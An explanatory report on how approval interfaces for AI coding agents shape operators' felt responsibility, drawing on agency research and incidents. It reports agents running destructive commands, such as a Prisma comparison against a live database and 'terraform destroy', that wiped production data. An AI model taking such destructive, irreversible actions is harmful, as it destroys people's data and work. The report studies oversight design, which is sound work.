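# How Interface Design for AI Agents Changes Operators' Felt Responsibility for Outcomes

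## What felt responsibility is, and how an AI agent asks for approval

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that uses tools to carry out tasks, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. Its operator is the person who instructs it, approves its actions or supervises it. Because an agent's mistakes can destroy data or leak secrets, many products pause before certain actions and ask the operator to allow or refuse them. Felt responsibility is the operator's sense of being answerable for the outcome. It may not match what the operator did, knew or could have prevented, and the interface's design may strengthen or weaken it even if nothing else about the work changes.

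### One command, from instruction to result

In July 2026 a developer lost the live database of a personal website when an AI agent ran a command with a harmless name. The fullest account is Antipov (2026), *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, a report for the Russian security site SecurityLab. The developer had connected Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 directly to the database and let it run commands on its own. While repairing the schema (the definition of the database's tables), the agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, a comparison command from the database tool Prisma. For this comparison Prisma empties and rebuilds a disposable "shadow" database, but the agent supplied the address of the live one, and all 22 tables were lost. The developer recovered most of the content from backups and other sources.

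That developer never saw a permission prompt, which is a request to allow or refuse one action before it runs. Suppose the agent had asked first and the developer had clicked "allow". The steps in that version include every point at which an interface can inform a person or fail to. The details below come mostly from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

The developer begins by telling the agent to fix the schema, without giving a database address or a list of permitted commands. Those come from settings and from the session's permission mode, which determines what runs without approval. According to Anthropic, current versions start interactive terminal sessions in auto mode, where a second model reviews actions instead of the operator. A developer who wants to be asked before most commands has to select Manual mode. Otherwise, the default determines how much they see.

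The agent may next write a plan. In plan mode it reads files, runs exploratory commands and drafts a proposal, and in most sessions it cannot edit the source until the developer approves. The approval screen lets the developer accept the plan and start the work either in auto mode or with manual approval of each edit. A developer who thinks of the click as a judgment on the plan is therefore also choosing how many approval requests will follow.

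The agent then works in a loop, which Anthropic describes as evaluating the request, calling a tool, receiving the result and repeating until the task is complete. In the database case, the tool call is the text of the command to run. Before running it, Claude Code compares that text with standing rules, which are permissions someone set in advance for a whole class of actions. Anthropic says Claude Code checks rules that refuse first, then rules that require a prompt, then rules that allow, and applies the first one that matches. A rule the developer saved last month, or one a colleague added to the project's shared settings, can let the command run without a prompt.

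If no rule settles the matter, the prompt appears. Anthropic's documented example has a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command itself, a line saying it requires approval, and four answers: yes; yes, and don't ask again for commands of this form; yes, and switch to auto mode; and no. In the same layout, our developer would see `prisma migrate diff` and, somewhere among its arguments, a long database address. To recognise the danger, the developer would have to know two things that the command text doesn't show: that the address belongs to the live site, and that Prisma empties whatever database is given in that position. When an agent attempts a more obviously destructive command, `prisma migrate reset --force`, Prisma blocks it and requires the agent to warn of the data loss, confirm whether the database is for development or production, and obtain explicit consent.

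The developer can attach a comment to "yes" or "no". With "no", the agent receives the comment as the reason for the refusal. With "yes", Claude Code runs the action first and delivers the comment after the result, so adding the note "only if this is the test copy" does not make the approval conditional.

When a command runs, another layer limits what it can reach. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the manual for its coding agent Codex, separates the sandbox (what the agent technically can do) from the approval policy (when it must ask). By default, local Codex sessions have no network access, and a command that needs it requires approval. A developer using Codex with a remote database would therefore probably be asked to approve network access, and the deletion of tables would still be invisible.

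The result comes last, and in the July incident the developer learned of it from the agent's own messages. The agent sent routine reports, then wrote that it had to stop and check for damage, and then that the database was gone and it was to blame. A log may remain afterwards. Codex can record each approval or denial and whether it came from the user or the configuration, but it exports these records only if someone turns the feature on.

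These elements also appear in other products. In *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) identified six design patterns across 22 agent systems, including visible plans and actions, controls for interrupting the agent or taking over, and user-written rules for when the agent must ask. They also note that showing too little detail about the agent's actions undermines oversight, while showing too much overwhelms the user. Because they surveyed designs, their study shows what operators can see and do but doesn't measure how responsible operators feel.

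### Four meanings of "responsible"

A second loss helps to separate the different ideas that the word "responsible" can cover. In February 2026, Claude Code wiped the course platform of DataTalks.Club, a community founded by the engineer Alexey Grigorev. He described what happened in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, writing as alexeyondata. He was using Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and records what exists in a "state file". On a new laptop without that file, Terraform began building everything a second time. Grigorev stopped it and told the agent to remove the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied over an archive containing the old state file, and the agent unpacked it into the working folder without his noticing. When the agent then proposed `terraform destroy`, which deletes whatever the state file lists, he thought the idea sensible.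 The command deleted the production database, which held two and a half years of students' work. Amazon's cloud service restored it a day later.

Grigorev did not click "allow" either. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he explained that he was running the agent in a mode that skips permission prompts. He saw the proposal and let it go ahead.

Causal responsibility belongs to whoever or whatever made a difference to the outcome. In this case, Grigorev forgot the state file, the agent unpacked the archive and ran the command, and Amazon's service deleted the snapshots along with the database. Earlier, Grigorev had put two projects into one Terraform setup, against the agent's advice, to save perhaps five to ten dollars a month. Fortune (2026) located the root cause in a small setup mistake on the new laptop, while Grigorev's own list of lessons begins with his over-reliance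 on the agent. Both can be right, because an outcome has many causes and each explanation covers only some of them.

Moral responsibility also requires that someone deserves blame or praise. Philosophers usually set two conditions for this, which *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) applies to people who supervise automated systems. The causal condition is that the person caused or contributed to the outcome. The epistemic condition is that the person understood the situation well enough to see what might follow and how to prevent it. The developer who clicks "allow" on the Prisma command plainly meets the causal condition, since a refusal would have stopped that command. It is much less clear whether the developer meets the epistemic condition. Ignorance is not a full excuse when a person could easily have checked, so the interface matters morally because it affects how easy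 checking is. A prompt that names the live database makes checking trivial, while a prompt with only a string of arguments requires the developer to investigate. Grigorev did not know about the swapped state file when he let the command run, but he did know that he hadn't verified whether the cleanup was finished, and he singles that out as his mistake.

Accountability is a social arrangement in which others can ask an identifiable person to explain a decision, and that person bears consequences for it. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) surveys definitions from several disciplines and finds that at their core is a relationship between the party who gives an account and the party entitled to demand it. The paper adopts a sequence of phases from the researcher Schillemans, in which the first party reports on its conduct, the two debate the report, and the second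 party reaches a judgement and may impose a sanction. Grigorev was the founder and ran his infrastructure alone, so he had no manager to put him through this process, but he published an explanation anyway. A bank employee who approved the same command might have to go through every phase while privately thinking the tool was at fault.

Grigorev still felt responsible. "This incident was my fault," he wrote, and he told Rootly that he did not blame Claude. This is one person's account, written afterwards for readers who know him as a Terraform teacher, so we can't infer from it how operators in general react. But it shows that a person can feel responsible for an agent's action without having clicked anything.

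These notions also diverge when researchers measure them. Faas and colleagues had 274 participants supervise a simulated delivery drone, then rate their own moral responsibility, causal contribution and knowledge on separate scales. The researchers scored decision accuracy separately. Participants whose interface offered only one selectable action decided most accurately but felt least responsible.

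### Agency, misplaced blame and missing blame

Part of feeling responsible is the sense of agency, the experience of causing an event through one's own action. It has two forms. The first is the immediate, unreflective feeling of having made something happen, as when a person presses a key and sees the screen respond. The second is a later judgement, reached by thinking back over what happened, about whether one caused the event. The two can conflict, as when a developer feels that they pressed "yes" but judges an hour later that the deletion they approved was the agent's doing. Psychologists often study the immediate feeling indirectly through intentional binding, the tendency to perceive a voluntary action and its effect as closer in time than they were.

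Sense of agency is not the same as accepting responsibility, and neither guarantees that a person will step in. *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports a study of self-driving cars. Overall, respondents said they accepted responsibility when operating such a car, but their sense of agency had no significant influence on their intention to take back control if something went wrong. The article uses "sense of responsibility" as the philosopher Hans Jonas did, to mean reflecting on an act's purpose and possible consequences before doing it. An operator can skip that reflection at the approval prompt and feel just as guilty afterwards.

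Other people may also misplace blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes the position of a person who takes the blame for a system over which they had limited control. She named it after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision. Her first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, where a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators inferred it from an auxiliary tank that stayed full. They concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers reported human error. Elish accepts that the operators' actions made the accident worse, but she objects that the coverage left out the designers of the control room, the managers who had put off repairs and the regulators. The term describes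 Grigorev poorly, because he chose the access, the mode and the shared setup himself. It applies fairly well to a developer whose employer configured the agent and whose approval prompt does not reveal that the database is live.

The opposite worry is that nobody is rightly to blame. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias starts from the principle that responsibility requires control. When a manufacturer specifies how a machine behaves, the operator can predict what it will do and so take responsibility for using it. Matthias imagines a vehicle on Mars that learns from the terrain it crosses and falls into a hole. The operator gave no command that led there. The programmer's algorithm was sound, and the vehicle chose its path using experience it had gathered after landing. Matthias calls this a responsibility gap because no one had enough control to answer for the loss.

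For coding agents the argument is weaker than it first looks, since someone gave the agent the database credentials and someone chose the permission mode. Matthias also considers an obvious remedy. Discussing a machine that diagnoses cancer, he asks whether a human expert could verify each result and take responsibility for it, and replies that if every machine could have such an expert, nobody would need the machine. Permission prompts rest on the assumption that he was wrong, and that one person can check the machine's work while keeping its speed. This works only if the person at the prompt has the knowledge and control that responsibility requires. Otherwise, that person is responsible in name only and is in Elish's crumple zone.

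### The interface choices, and what they can change

Several design choices can affect how responsible an operator feels. Designers decide whether the operator performs an action or delegates it to a machine, how many answers a prompt offers, and which answer is preselected. They also decide how much information about consequences a prompt includes and how often prompts appear. An approval may cover a single command or a whole batch, and it may apply only now or remain in effect for months. It may come from a person or from a model acting on that person's behalf.

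Any of these choices may affect felt responsibility, which researchers mostly measure by asking people. They may also affect the catch rate, which is the share of harmful actions that a reviewer blocks. Most studies of agent approval measure only the catch rate. Both differ from actual control, which is what the operator could have prevented, changed or reversed with the access, time and information available. Grigorev could have stopped the command but lacked the information that would have led him to, and he still felt responsible. He then withdrew the agent's permission to execute Terraform commands and began running the destructive ones himself. This gave him more control, regardless of how responsible he felt.

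## How handing the action to a machine weakens the sense of agency

When Grigorev let Claude Code run `terraform destroy`, he gave an instruction and the agent did the rest. Delegating like this may change how much people feel they caused the result, with or without a permission prompt. Psychologists have studied the sense of agency for more than twenty years using key presses and tones, and more recently using autopilots, robots and computers that take orders. They measure it indirectly or by asking people how much they caused or controlled an event. The sense of agency is close to felt responsibility but not the same, and none of the experiments below measured how many harmful actions people block.

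### How intentional binding works

The simplest way to measure the sense of agency is to ask people directly, but "Did you do that?" is an odd question for someone who has just pressed a key with nobody else around. Researchers looked for indirect measures partly because of this oddness, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Sense of Agency*. The indirect measure they use most is intentional binding.

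In the common version, a participant presses a key at a moment of their choosing, hears a tone after, say, 400 milliseconds, and estimates the gap. An answer of 330 is an error of minus 70 milliseconds. People are bad at judging such short times, so the experimenter varies the delay, repeats the trial dozens of times and averages the errors. The experimenter then compares this average with the average from other trials, such as those in which one tone follows another, or in which a machine pushes the key down under the participant's finger. If participants judge the gap as shorter after a voluntary press, researchers take the difference as a sign that participants felt they had produced the tone.

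*The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* (Wen, Kuroki and Asama, 2019) describes an older version of the test, in which participants watch a clock hand that goes round once every 2.56 seconds and report where it stood at the key press or at the tone. When the press causes the tone, people tend to judge the press to be later than it was and the tone to be earlier. The clock method shows which of the two judgments shifted, which interval estimates can't, but interval estimates suit complicated tasks better.

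The link to agency goes back to an experiment that Patrick Haggard and colleagues published in 2002. They also used a magnetic pulse to the brain to make the participant's finger twitch. *Evaluating the Bayesian causal inference model of intentional binding through computational modeling* reports that the gap between this involuntary twitch and the tone seemed longer to participants than it was. A shortened gap therefore seemed to be a sign that the action was intended.

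Intentional binding is a measure for groups, so an employer could not use it to find out how one particular operator feels. Wen and colleagues call it very noisy and point out that each estimate interrupts the task. A conference abstract, *Intentional binding: unintentional artifact?*, compared group averages with individual results in two datasets. The averages shifted as expected, but 15 of 35 people in one dataset and 11 of 20 in the other had a mean shift in the opposite direction for either the action or the outcome.

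### An autopilot with four settings

The experiment closest to an approval click is a flight simulation from 2012. Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, asked 13 people at the French aerospace laboratory, none with particular expertise in flying, to watch an aircraft follow its route. When another aircraft got in the way, the plane needed a new heading. The simulator always detected the conflict itself. The researchers varied who did the rest:

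| Setting | Chooses the heading | Enters it | Presses the button that engages it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator does everything | Participant | Participant | Participant |
| Autopilot suggests | Autopilot | Participant | Participant |
| Autopilot prepares | Autopilot | Autopilot | Participant |
| Autopilot does everything | Autopilot | Autopilot | Autopilot |

After the button press, participants waited 750, 1,500 or 2,250 milliseconds for a message showing whether the manoeuvre had resolved the conflict. They estimated the delay on a scale from zero to three seconds. After each block of nine trials, they also rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre.

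The estimates grew longer with every step up in automation, which the researchers interpreted as a gradual loss of agency. The effect was large (F(3,36) = 26.15, partial eta squared = 0.69). The level of automation accounted for 69 per cent of the variation in estimates once other known influences were set aside. The causation ratings also fell at every step (F(3,36) = 46.20, partial eta squared = 0.79).

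The "autopilot prepares" setting has nearly the same structure as a permission prompt. The machine works out what to do and prepares it, and the person presses one button to start it. Participants pressed the same button in every setting except full automation and judged the same interval afterward, but their estimates still differed. The press alone therefore did not determine how strongly they connected themselves with the result. Choosing the heading and entering it by hand seem to have contributed, even though both were finished before the interval began.

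These numbers need to be interpreted cautiously. Each participant gave only three estimates for each combination of setting and delay. Automation made no reliable difference at the shortest delay, and Berberian and colleagues had no firm explanation for that. Under full automation there was no key press, so participants timed the gap from a green light and a sound, which makes that setting hard to compare with the others. The researchers also correlated each person's time estimates with their ratings and got an average of −0.84. This is not strong evidence that the two measure the same thing, because each correlation rests on only four points, and any two quantities that both change steadily with automation will correlate strongly over so few.

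Participants who did less said they had caused less, and their ratings may be correct. Berberian and colleagues changed participants' actual share of the work along with their sense of agency, so the experiment doesn't show that people underrate their part.

### How much help it takes

In most later work, heavy assistance lowers the sense of agency, though a moderate amount often does not. In 2012 David Coyle and colleagues gave people a pointing task with four levels of computer help. *Replicating and Applying a Neuro-Cognitive Experimental Technique in HCI Research* (2013) summarises their finding that people kept their sense of agency up to a certain level of help and lost some of it beyond that, even though the computer had correctly identified their goal and helped them reach it.

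Recent experiments with robots have also found that more assistance lowers the sense of agency. *Swarm UIs* (Jobert, Korghlou and colleagues, CHI 2026) reports three experiments with interfaces made of many small robotic modules that move together to help with a task. The experiments compared nine levels of assistance, which differed in how autonomous the modules were and how they coordinated. More assistance reduced the sense of agency on both easy and hard tasks. An earlier study by the same group, *Effect of Robotic Modular Interface Assistance Type on Sense of Agency* (Jobert, Leone and colleagues, 2025), found that more autonomy had the same effect. *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025) found the same for more assistance from a robot whose controller blended the user's commands with its own.

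Some assistance strengthens the sense of agency. *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control* (Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian, 2023) describes a pointing task by Wen and colleagues in which the computer ignored the user's wrong commands. Users felt more in control than when the computer obeyed every command, although they actually had less control over the pointer. The paper also reports a proposal by Ueda and colleagues that could explain why assistance sometimes strengthens the sense of agency and sometimes weakens it. They suggest that assistance improves performance and that people credit themselves with the improvement until automation passes about 90 per cent. Beyond that level, performance keeps improving, but people can no longer credit themselves with it.

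A coding agent that writes and runs every command after one sentence of instruction is probably past that threshold, though a percentage from a laboratory control task doesn't apply directly to software work. If it is, making the agent more predictable may not help much, because in the 2026 swarm experiments the predictability of the modules mattered only for the least assistive techniques. However, Vantrepotte and colleagues cite work by Le Goff and colleagues in which a system that announced what it was about to do improved both the operators' sense of agency and their performance. The two findings come from different tasks, and neither establishes what would happen with an agent that announces forty commands in a row.

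### Instructing a computer that then acts

An autopilot takes over part of a task the person could see and understand, whereas someone using an AI agent more often gives an instruction and waits. Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026) studied a small-scale version of that situation in two online experiments, reported in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*.

Researchers recruited 36 people for the opening experiment and analysed data from 35. In each round, the participant pressed a key, which produced a beep. A synthetic voice then spoke a direction, and a square on the screen moved that way. In half the rounds, the participant chose the direction with an arrow key. In the other half, they pressed the space bar and the computer picked a direction at random. Before each round, participants learned which time gap they would have to estimate. On the corrected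 scores, they underestimated the gap between key press and beep, showed no reliable error for the gap between beep and voice, and overestimated the gap between voice and movement. Choosing the direction made no difference to their estimates.

The follow-up experiment removed the beep and turned the square into a ghost in a simple game, where each move won or lost ten points. The analysis included 47 of the 50 participants. On average, they judged the gap between their key press and the computer's voice to be 41.9 milliseconds shorter than it was, a reliable binding effect. They judged the gap between the voice and the ghost's movement to be 30.6 milliseconds longer than it was, which did not differ reliably from zero (p = .059), so the experiment found no reliable binding for the outcome.

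Participants also periodically rated how far they had caused the ghost to move, from 0 ("I did not cause the movement") to 4 ("It was me who caused the movement"). Ratings were mostly high when participants had chosen the direction and mostly low when they had pressed the space bar, whether the resulting random move won or lost points. Didion and colleagues conclude that people immediately feel agency over the computer's first response to their instruction but not over the final outcome, although they can judge afterwards that they caused the outcome if their instruction was specific. They advise designers who want users to take responsibility to make those users stop and reflect.

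The evidence for the missing sense of agency is weaker than it looks, because the last interval began when the computer spoke, not when the participant acted. Participants were estimating the time between two outside events, and such events normally show no binding. *Increased temporal binding during voluntary motor task under local anesthesia* notes that outside events tend to seem further apart than they are when the person makes no movement. We would therefore expect no binding in that interval even if a participant felt entirely in control of the ghost.

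Didion and colleagues took this arrangement from an experiment on pairs of people by Pfister and colleagues, in which a leader's key press prompted a follower to press another key. Neither person showed binding for the final effect, even though the follower's key press had produced it. The absence of binding is therefore hard to interpret as a sense that somebody else caused the effect. A better test would have people estimate the whole time from their key press to the ghost's movement, and compare those estimates with ones from rounds in which they moved the ghost directly after the same delay. Without such rounds, the experiments can't show that people feel less agency when they instruct a computer than when they act themselves. The closest evidence comes from people giving orders to other people. Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian (2022), in *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, report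 an experiment by Caspar and colleagues in which commanders had a weaker sense of agency when they coerced someone else into acting than when they acted themselves.

People underestimate long gaps more than short ones, so Didion and colleagues subtracted the error that each gap's length would predict and analysed what remained. They appear to have fitted that prediction to all the gaps together. If so, the remainders must average about zero, and a negative value for one gap requires a positive value for the other. The values of −41.9 and +30.6 milliseconds would then show that people shortened one gap relative to the other in their estimates, but not that anyone underestimated the first by 41.9 milliseconds. The researchers report that the raw errors followed a similar pattern.

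The ratings are the more useful result for AI agents, but they have two limits. First, choosing a direction not only made the instruction more specific but also gave participants real control over where the ghost went. Pressing the space bar left the direction to chance, so participants who denied causing the move were largely right. Most instructions to an agent fall between these extremes. "Fix the schema" doesn't dictate a command, but the agent doesn't pick its commands at random either. Second, when participants could choose, they went for the points in 99.23 per cent of rounds, and the researchers excluded the few exceptions. The results therefore include no ratings of a specific instruction that led to a loss, which is the case an operator faces after telling an agent to remove some duplicates and finding the database gone.

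### Results that run the other way

Binding and reported control moved in opposite directions in a study at the University of East Anglia, which suggests that they measure different things. In *Working with an Online Artificial Partner* (Le, Burke and Bayliss, 2026), people watched a growing circle and stopped it by pressing the space bar. The later they stopped it, the fewer points they lost, but if they waited too long it turned red and they lost the most. They played sometimes alone and sometimes with "Bobby", a smiling emoji introduced as an artificial partner that could also stop the circle. Bobby was a simple program set to step in on 30 per cent of trials, and only late.

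A tone sounded at the key press, and the circle changed colour up to about a second later. Participants then held down the space bar for as long as they thought the gap had lasted, and rated their control over the outcome from 1 to 100. The comparison used only trials in which the participant, not Bobby, had stopped the circle.

Among the 123 people in the first analysis, average control fell from 68.7 when they played alone to 63.5 when Bobby could act. Their reproduced gaps also shrank, from 98 to 91 per cent of the true length, which indicates stronger binding. In a second experiment with 102 people, control again fell, from 71.6 to 62.0, and the reproduced gap shrank from 89 to 84 per cent. When Bobby watched but could not intervene, a condition added in the second experiment, neither measure differed reliably from playing alone.

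The evidence for the fall in reported control is solid. The rise in binding is small, and the Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit a difference than no difference, reached only 2.3 in the first experiment and 3 with both combined. Le and colleagues suggest that Bobby made the key press more of a choice. A person playing alone had to act or take the worst loss, while one playing with Bobby could leave the action to him. Having to consider that Bobby might act would also lower the participant's ratings of control.

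Whether the partner is human or artificial doesn't seem to matter much. In a University of East Anglia thesis, *The sense of agency when working with human and robotic partners*, participants reported less control whether they were told their partner was a human, a robotic avatar or a preprogrammed computer. But Le and colleagues cite an experiment by Ciardo and colleagues in which a robot lowered people's ratings and a mechanical pump did not, so the partner may have to look capable of deciding something, as an AI agent easily would.

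Participants could stop the circle equally well with or without Bobby, but they reported less control when he was present. This matters for felt responsibility because, unlike in the flight simulator, the action was fully their own.

Vantrepotte and colleagues found a different reversal. In their experiment, 34 people saw a cloud of moving dots and had to press the arrow key that avoided it. They chose the arrow themselves on half the trials and had to follow one the computer had already selected on the other half. The computer was sometimes less accurate than the participants, sometimes about as accurate and sometimes more accurate, and it displayed its confidence on half the trials. A neutral sound followed each press, and participants estimated the delay between the press and the sound.

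Binding was strongest with the least reliable system, where people underestimated the delay by an average of 159 milliseconds, compared with 127 for the most reliable one. This difference appeared only when the system displayed its confidence. Without that display, binding was stronger for presses the computer dictated (156 milliseconds) than for presses people chose freely (121). This is the opposite of what Berberian and colleagues' work would suggest, and it is hard to reconcile with the reports of the drone supervisors who had only one selectable action and felt least responsible.

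Vantrepotte and colleagues explain the pattern by effort. They argue that people who can't trust a system put more attention into the task, and that binding reflects this attention. That is plausible, but a short estimate would then partly reflect how hard somebody was concentrating. The sound was also the same whether or not the participant had avoided the dots, so the estimates concern the link between finger and sound and provide little information about the decision. They can't be compared with ratings of agency, because the researchers deliberately did not collect any, to avoid biasing later questions about how acceptable the system was.

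### Does binding measure agency at all?

Some psychologists think that binding occurs between any two events the brain takes to be cause and effect, such as a key press and the tone that follows it, and that intention has nothing to do with it. NeuroBanter's *Intentional binding without intentional action* (2019) explains this "causal binding" view and introduces the experiment by Suzuki and colleagues that tested it in virtual reality. Participants either pressed a virtual button or passively watched a replica of their own arm press it. Watching shortened the perceived interval between the press and its effect by a similar amount.

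Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024), in *Intentional binding*, repeated the experiment and got a different result. FORRT's catalogue of replications, in its entry *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action*, lists theirs as a failed replication and quotes them as finding "systematically greater compression for active than passive trials". This evidence suggests that intention adds to the compression.

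Kong, Aberkane and colleagues (2023), in *No Evidence in Favour of the Existence of 'Intentional' Binding*, used physical key presses to test whether intention itself produces binding. They argue that many earlier comparisons mixed up several differences. A person who presses a key also feels their finger move and knows when the press is coming, while a person who hears two tones has neither cue. So they compared a voluntary press, a press in which the experimenter pushed the participant's finger down, and a tone in place of a press. A signal on the screen made the opening event about equally predictable in all three. They found no difference between voluntary and passive presses in the first 24 people, so they enlarged the sample to 44 in case they had missed one. Voluntary presses still produced no more binding than passive ones. Both produced more than the tone did, which suggests that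 binding depends on movement and prediction rather than intention.

Le and colleagues accept that causation alone can produce binding, but they cite work suggesting that comparing conditions with the same causal link can still isolate the part due to voluntary action. In their experiment, people pressed the same key to stop the same circle with and without Bobby, so causation alone can't easily explain the difference in binding. The difference could still reflect something other than agency, such as attention.

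A more recent experiment makes the measure look less promising for studying human work with machines. Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency*, had people steer a cursor to a virtual button alone, jointly with a computer or jointly with another person, using motorised arms that let them feel their partner's pull. Average binding did not differ between the three conditions. People who reported more agency showed more binding when they worked with another person, but not when they worked with the computer. Woolford and Suzuki conclude that binding mostly reflects how well people can predict the movement and its effect.

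It would not be safe to call the dispute closed, since competent groups keep getting opposite results from similar set-ups.

### From key presses to agents that work for hours

The longest delay in any of these experiments was 2.25 seconds. An agent may work for three hours between receiving an instruction and deleting a table, and asking whether an interval that long felt slightly shorter is not meaningful. At most, binding could apply to the click on "allow" and whatever appears on the screen immediately afterwards. An operator might well feel that they made the prompt disappear and the command start, but that would not show whether they feel any connection with what the command does to the database.

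Ratings carry over better to coding agents, because people can judge their part in an event long after it has happened. The flight simulator results suggest that operators who approve a ready-made command will feel less like the cause of its effects than those who work out the command and type it themselves. Results from Didion and colleagues' ghost game suggest that operators will credit or blame themselves more if they specify what the agent should do than if they let it choose. The Bobby results suggest that operators may feel less in control just because the agent could have acted instead. These are predictions about coding agents based on short games with trivial stakes, and they concern how much operators feel they caused or controlled an outcome. Operators would have to be asked separately how answerable they feel for it.

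It is less certain whether a weaker sense of agency also makes people worse at stopping mistakes. Pagliari and colleagues argue that a weaker sense of agency can make operators disengage. They cite one experiment in which drivers using cruise control were slower to brake in an emergency, and another in which drivers failed to prevent a crash even though they kept their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road, as the car had reminded them to. Both experiments show that automation can delay or prevent intervention, but they don't separate a lost sense of agency from inattention or misplaced trust. An operator with a strong sense of agency could still approve a command they don't understand.

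Over several hours, a person's judgement can also draw on factors absent from laboratory tasks, such as who set up the permissions, what the agent warned about and which checks the person skipped. Grigorev had delegated nearly everything, so by these results he should have felt little agency over the deletion. Yet he blamed himself because he remembered letting the command go ahead without verifying that the cleanup was finished.

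## Default-accept buttons and choices with one option

Grigorev let the deletion of his database go ahead by not objecting. A default is what happens when a person does nothing, so designers of agent tools set one whenever they decide what the software does with an unanswered request. They can also require an answer but make "yes" easier to give than "no", for instance by listing it first or assigning it to the Enter key. Treating silence as approval and making "yes" easier probably both produce more approvals, but it is less obvious that they make operators feel less responsible for what they approved.

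### Defaults in current agent tools

Claude Code's screen for approving a plan lists "Yes, and use auto mode" first and "No, keep planning" last. Anthropic warns that pressing Shift+Tab on this screen approves the plan. When no approval screen is open, Shift+Tab only switches the permission mode, so a developer who presses it to leave plan mode just as the plan appears approves the plan unintentionally.

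Enter causes more trouble because people constantly press it for other reasons. One user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, was typing a message when the agent opened a pop-up asking to check out files, which can overwrite recent work with an older version. The user pressed Enter to send the message and approved the pop-up instead. "There goes my workspace files," the user wrote in the bug report, *1.5.5 Popup grabbing &lt;enter&gt; key again wiping out code*. In another thread, *Enter key short cut not working on macOS to run terminal command*, someone reports accidentally running commands several times because the prompt took over the keyboard. *Enter key does not approve shell commands in Agents Window* describes the opposite problem and asks for Enter to approve. An operator who approves commands all day has good reason to want a fast key. But a log that records only "approved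 by user" would not distinguish accidental approvals from considered ones.

Some tools go ahead if the user doesn't respond. In Jules, Google's coding agent, a timer eventually approves the plan if the user navigates away, "so there is no need to babysit", according to Google's *Reviewing plans & giving feedback*. A second agent now criticises automatically approved plans, and Google's *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (2026) reports a 9.5 per cent reduction in task failures. This may well improve the plans, but a user can still approve one just by leaving the page.

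Claude Code briefly had a countdown too. In version 2.1.198, if the agent asked a multiple-choice question and got no reply for 60 seconds, the software prompted the model to use its best judgment. nocode.tech reports that the countdown was visible only in the last 20 seconds. These dialogs are separate from permission prompts but can matter just as much. Anthropic's example is the choice of database for a new project. Anthropic has since made the dialogs wait by default, though users can turn a timeout back on. A timeout is appealing because work otherwise stops until the user comes back, as Tsukuboshi (2026) explains in *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)*. Microsoft's VS Code editor has a similar setting that accepts edits after a delay, and the *AI settings reference* from Microsoft lists it as off by default.

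Treating silence as refusal isn't always cautious, because it can remove a check that the user explicitly requested. In *Don't skip plan mode if I don't respond fast enough*, a Cursor user describes asking for plan mode, switching to another task, and returning to find that the agent had taken the lack of response as a rejection of plan mode.

Refusing can also take more work than consenting. In xAI's coding agent, pressing "a" approves a plan, while requesting changes means pressing "s", typing notes and then pressing Enter. xAI's *Plan Mode* also lists a single key for quitting, but that key turns plan mode off altogether. gabrielvaz reports in *Permission prompt blocks execution when using Codex (no option proceeds)* that Happy, a Codex client, offered two kinds of "Yes" and one alternative, "Stop and explain what to do". Some of this extra work is hard to avoid, because "no" alone gives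 an agent little information about what to try instead.

Coding agents often apply file edits before the developer decides whether to accept them. GitHub (2025) renamed the buttons for reviewing Copilot's edits "Keep" and "Undo" to reflect this better. In VS Code, staging a change for version control automatically keeps it. Microsoft's *Review and revert agent changes* notes that changes made through terminal commands don't appear in this review. A developer can therefore accept an edit while doing something else and finish the review without seeing everything the agent changed.

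### Why people leave defaults alone

The best general evidence comes from *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019), a meta-analysis of 58 datasets covering 73,675 people. The datasets compared opting in with opting out in areas such as health, the environment and consumer purchases. Preselecting an option increased its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). In studies with a yes-or-no choice, the average difference was about 27 percentage points. Results varied widely. Preselection reliably increased uptake in 46 datasets, had no reliable effect in ten and reliably reduced uptake in two.

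Jachimowicz and colleagues tested three explanations for why defaults work. People may read the default as a recommendation from whoever designed the choice, stay with it because switching takes effort, or treat it as the existing state of affairs and see any alternative as a loss. Two trained coders rated how likely each study's design was to trigger each process. Defaults worked better in studies rated higher for an implied recommendation (b = 0.32, p = .038) or for a sense of the status quo (b = 0.31, p = .044). Effort made no detectable difference (b = −0.05, p = .75), but Jachimowicz and colleagues caution against dismissing it, because few of the studies varied it much. Effort can vary a great deal outside the laboratory. Chile, for example, once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box and later required a notarised statement.

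Each explanation has a plausible counterpart in agent tools. An operator may assume that the company behind the agent put "yes" first because "yes" is usually safe. A "Keep" button makes the agent's edit the status quo, and pressing Enter makes approval nearly effortless. Jachimowicz and colleagues also found that defaults had larger effects in consumer choices, and suggest that people may hold weaker preferences there. If so, defaults could be powerful in agent tools too, since few operators have a strong preference between two ways of comparing database schemas. Time pressure would strengthen the effect, as *The Limits of Defaults* (White, Jiang and Albarracín, 2021) found that the default had a larger advantage when people had little time to decide.

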